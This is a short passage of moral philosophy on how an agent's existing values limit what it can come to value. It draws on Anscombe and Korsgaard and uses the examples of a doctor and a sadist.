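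Agency adds a few more constraints. An agent has to treat something as a reason, and if Anscombe is right, it has to see something attractive in whatever it values. It will also usually have reason to stay alive and able to think clearly, because these help with almost any goal. A Kantian might try to base morality on what every agent needs as a means, but getting from the sadist's concern for his own needs to a reason to care about other people's is as hard here as it was for Korsgaard.

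The values an agent already has set much tighter limits. The doctor could take up the violin, or start collecting mud, without changing much else that she values. She couldn't come to value comforting lies while honesty stayed central to her values, because she would judge each new lie by the standard it broke. To value them, she would have to change much of what she now uses to decide what is worth valuing. The sadist would find it just as hard to come to value kindness.
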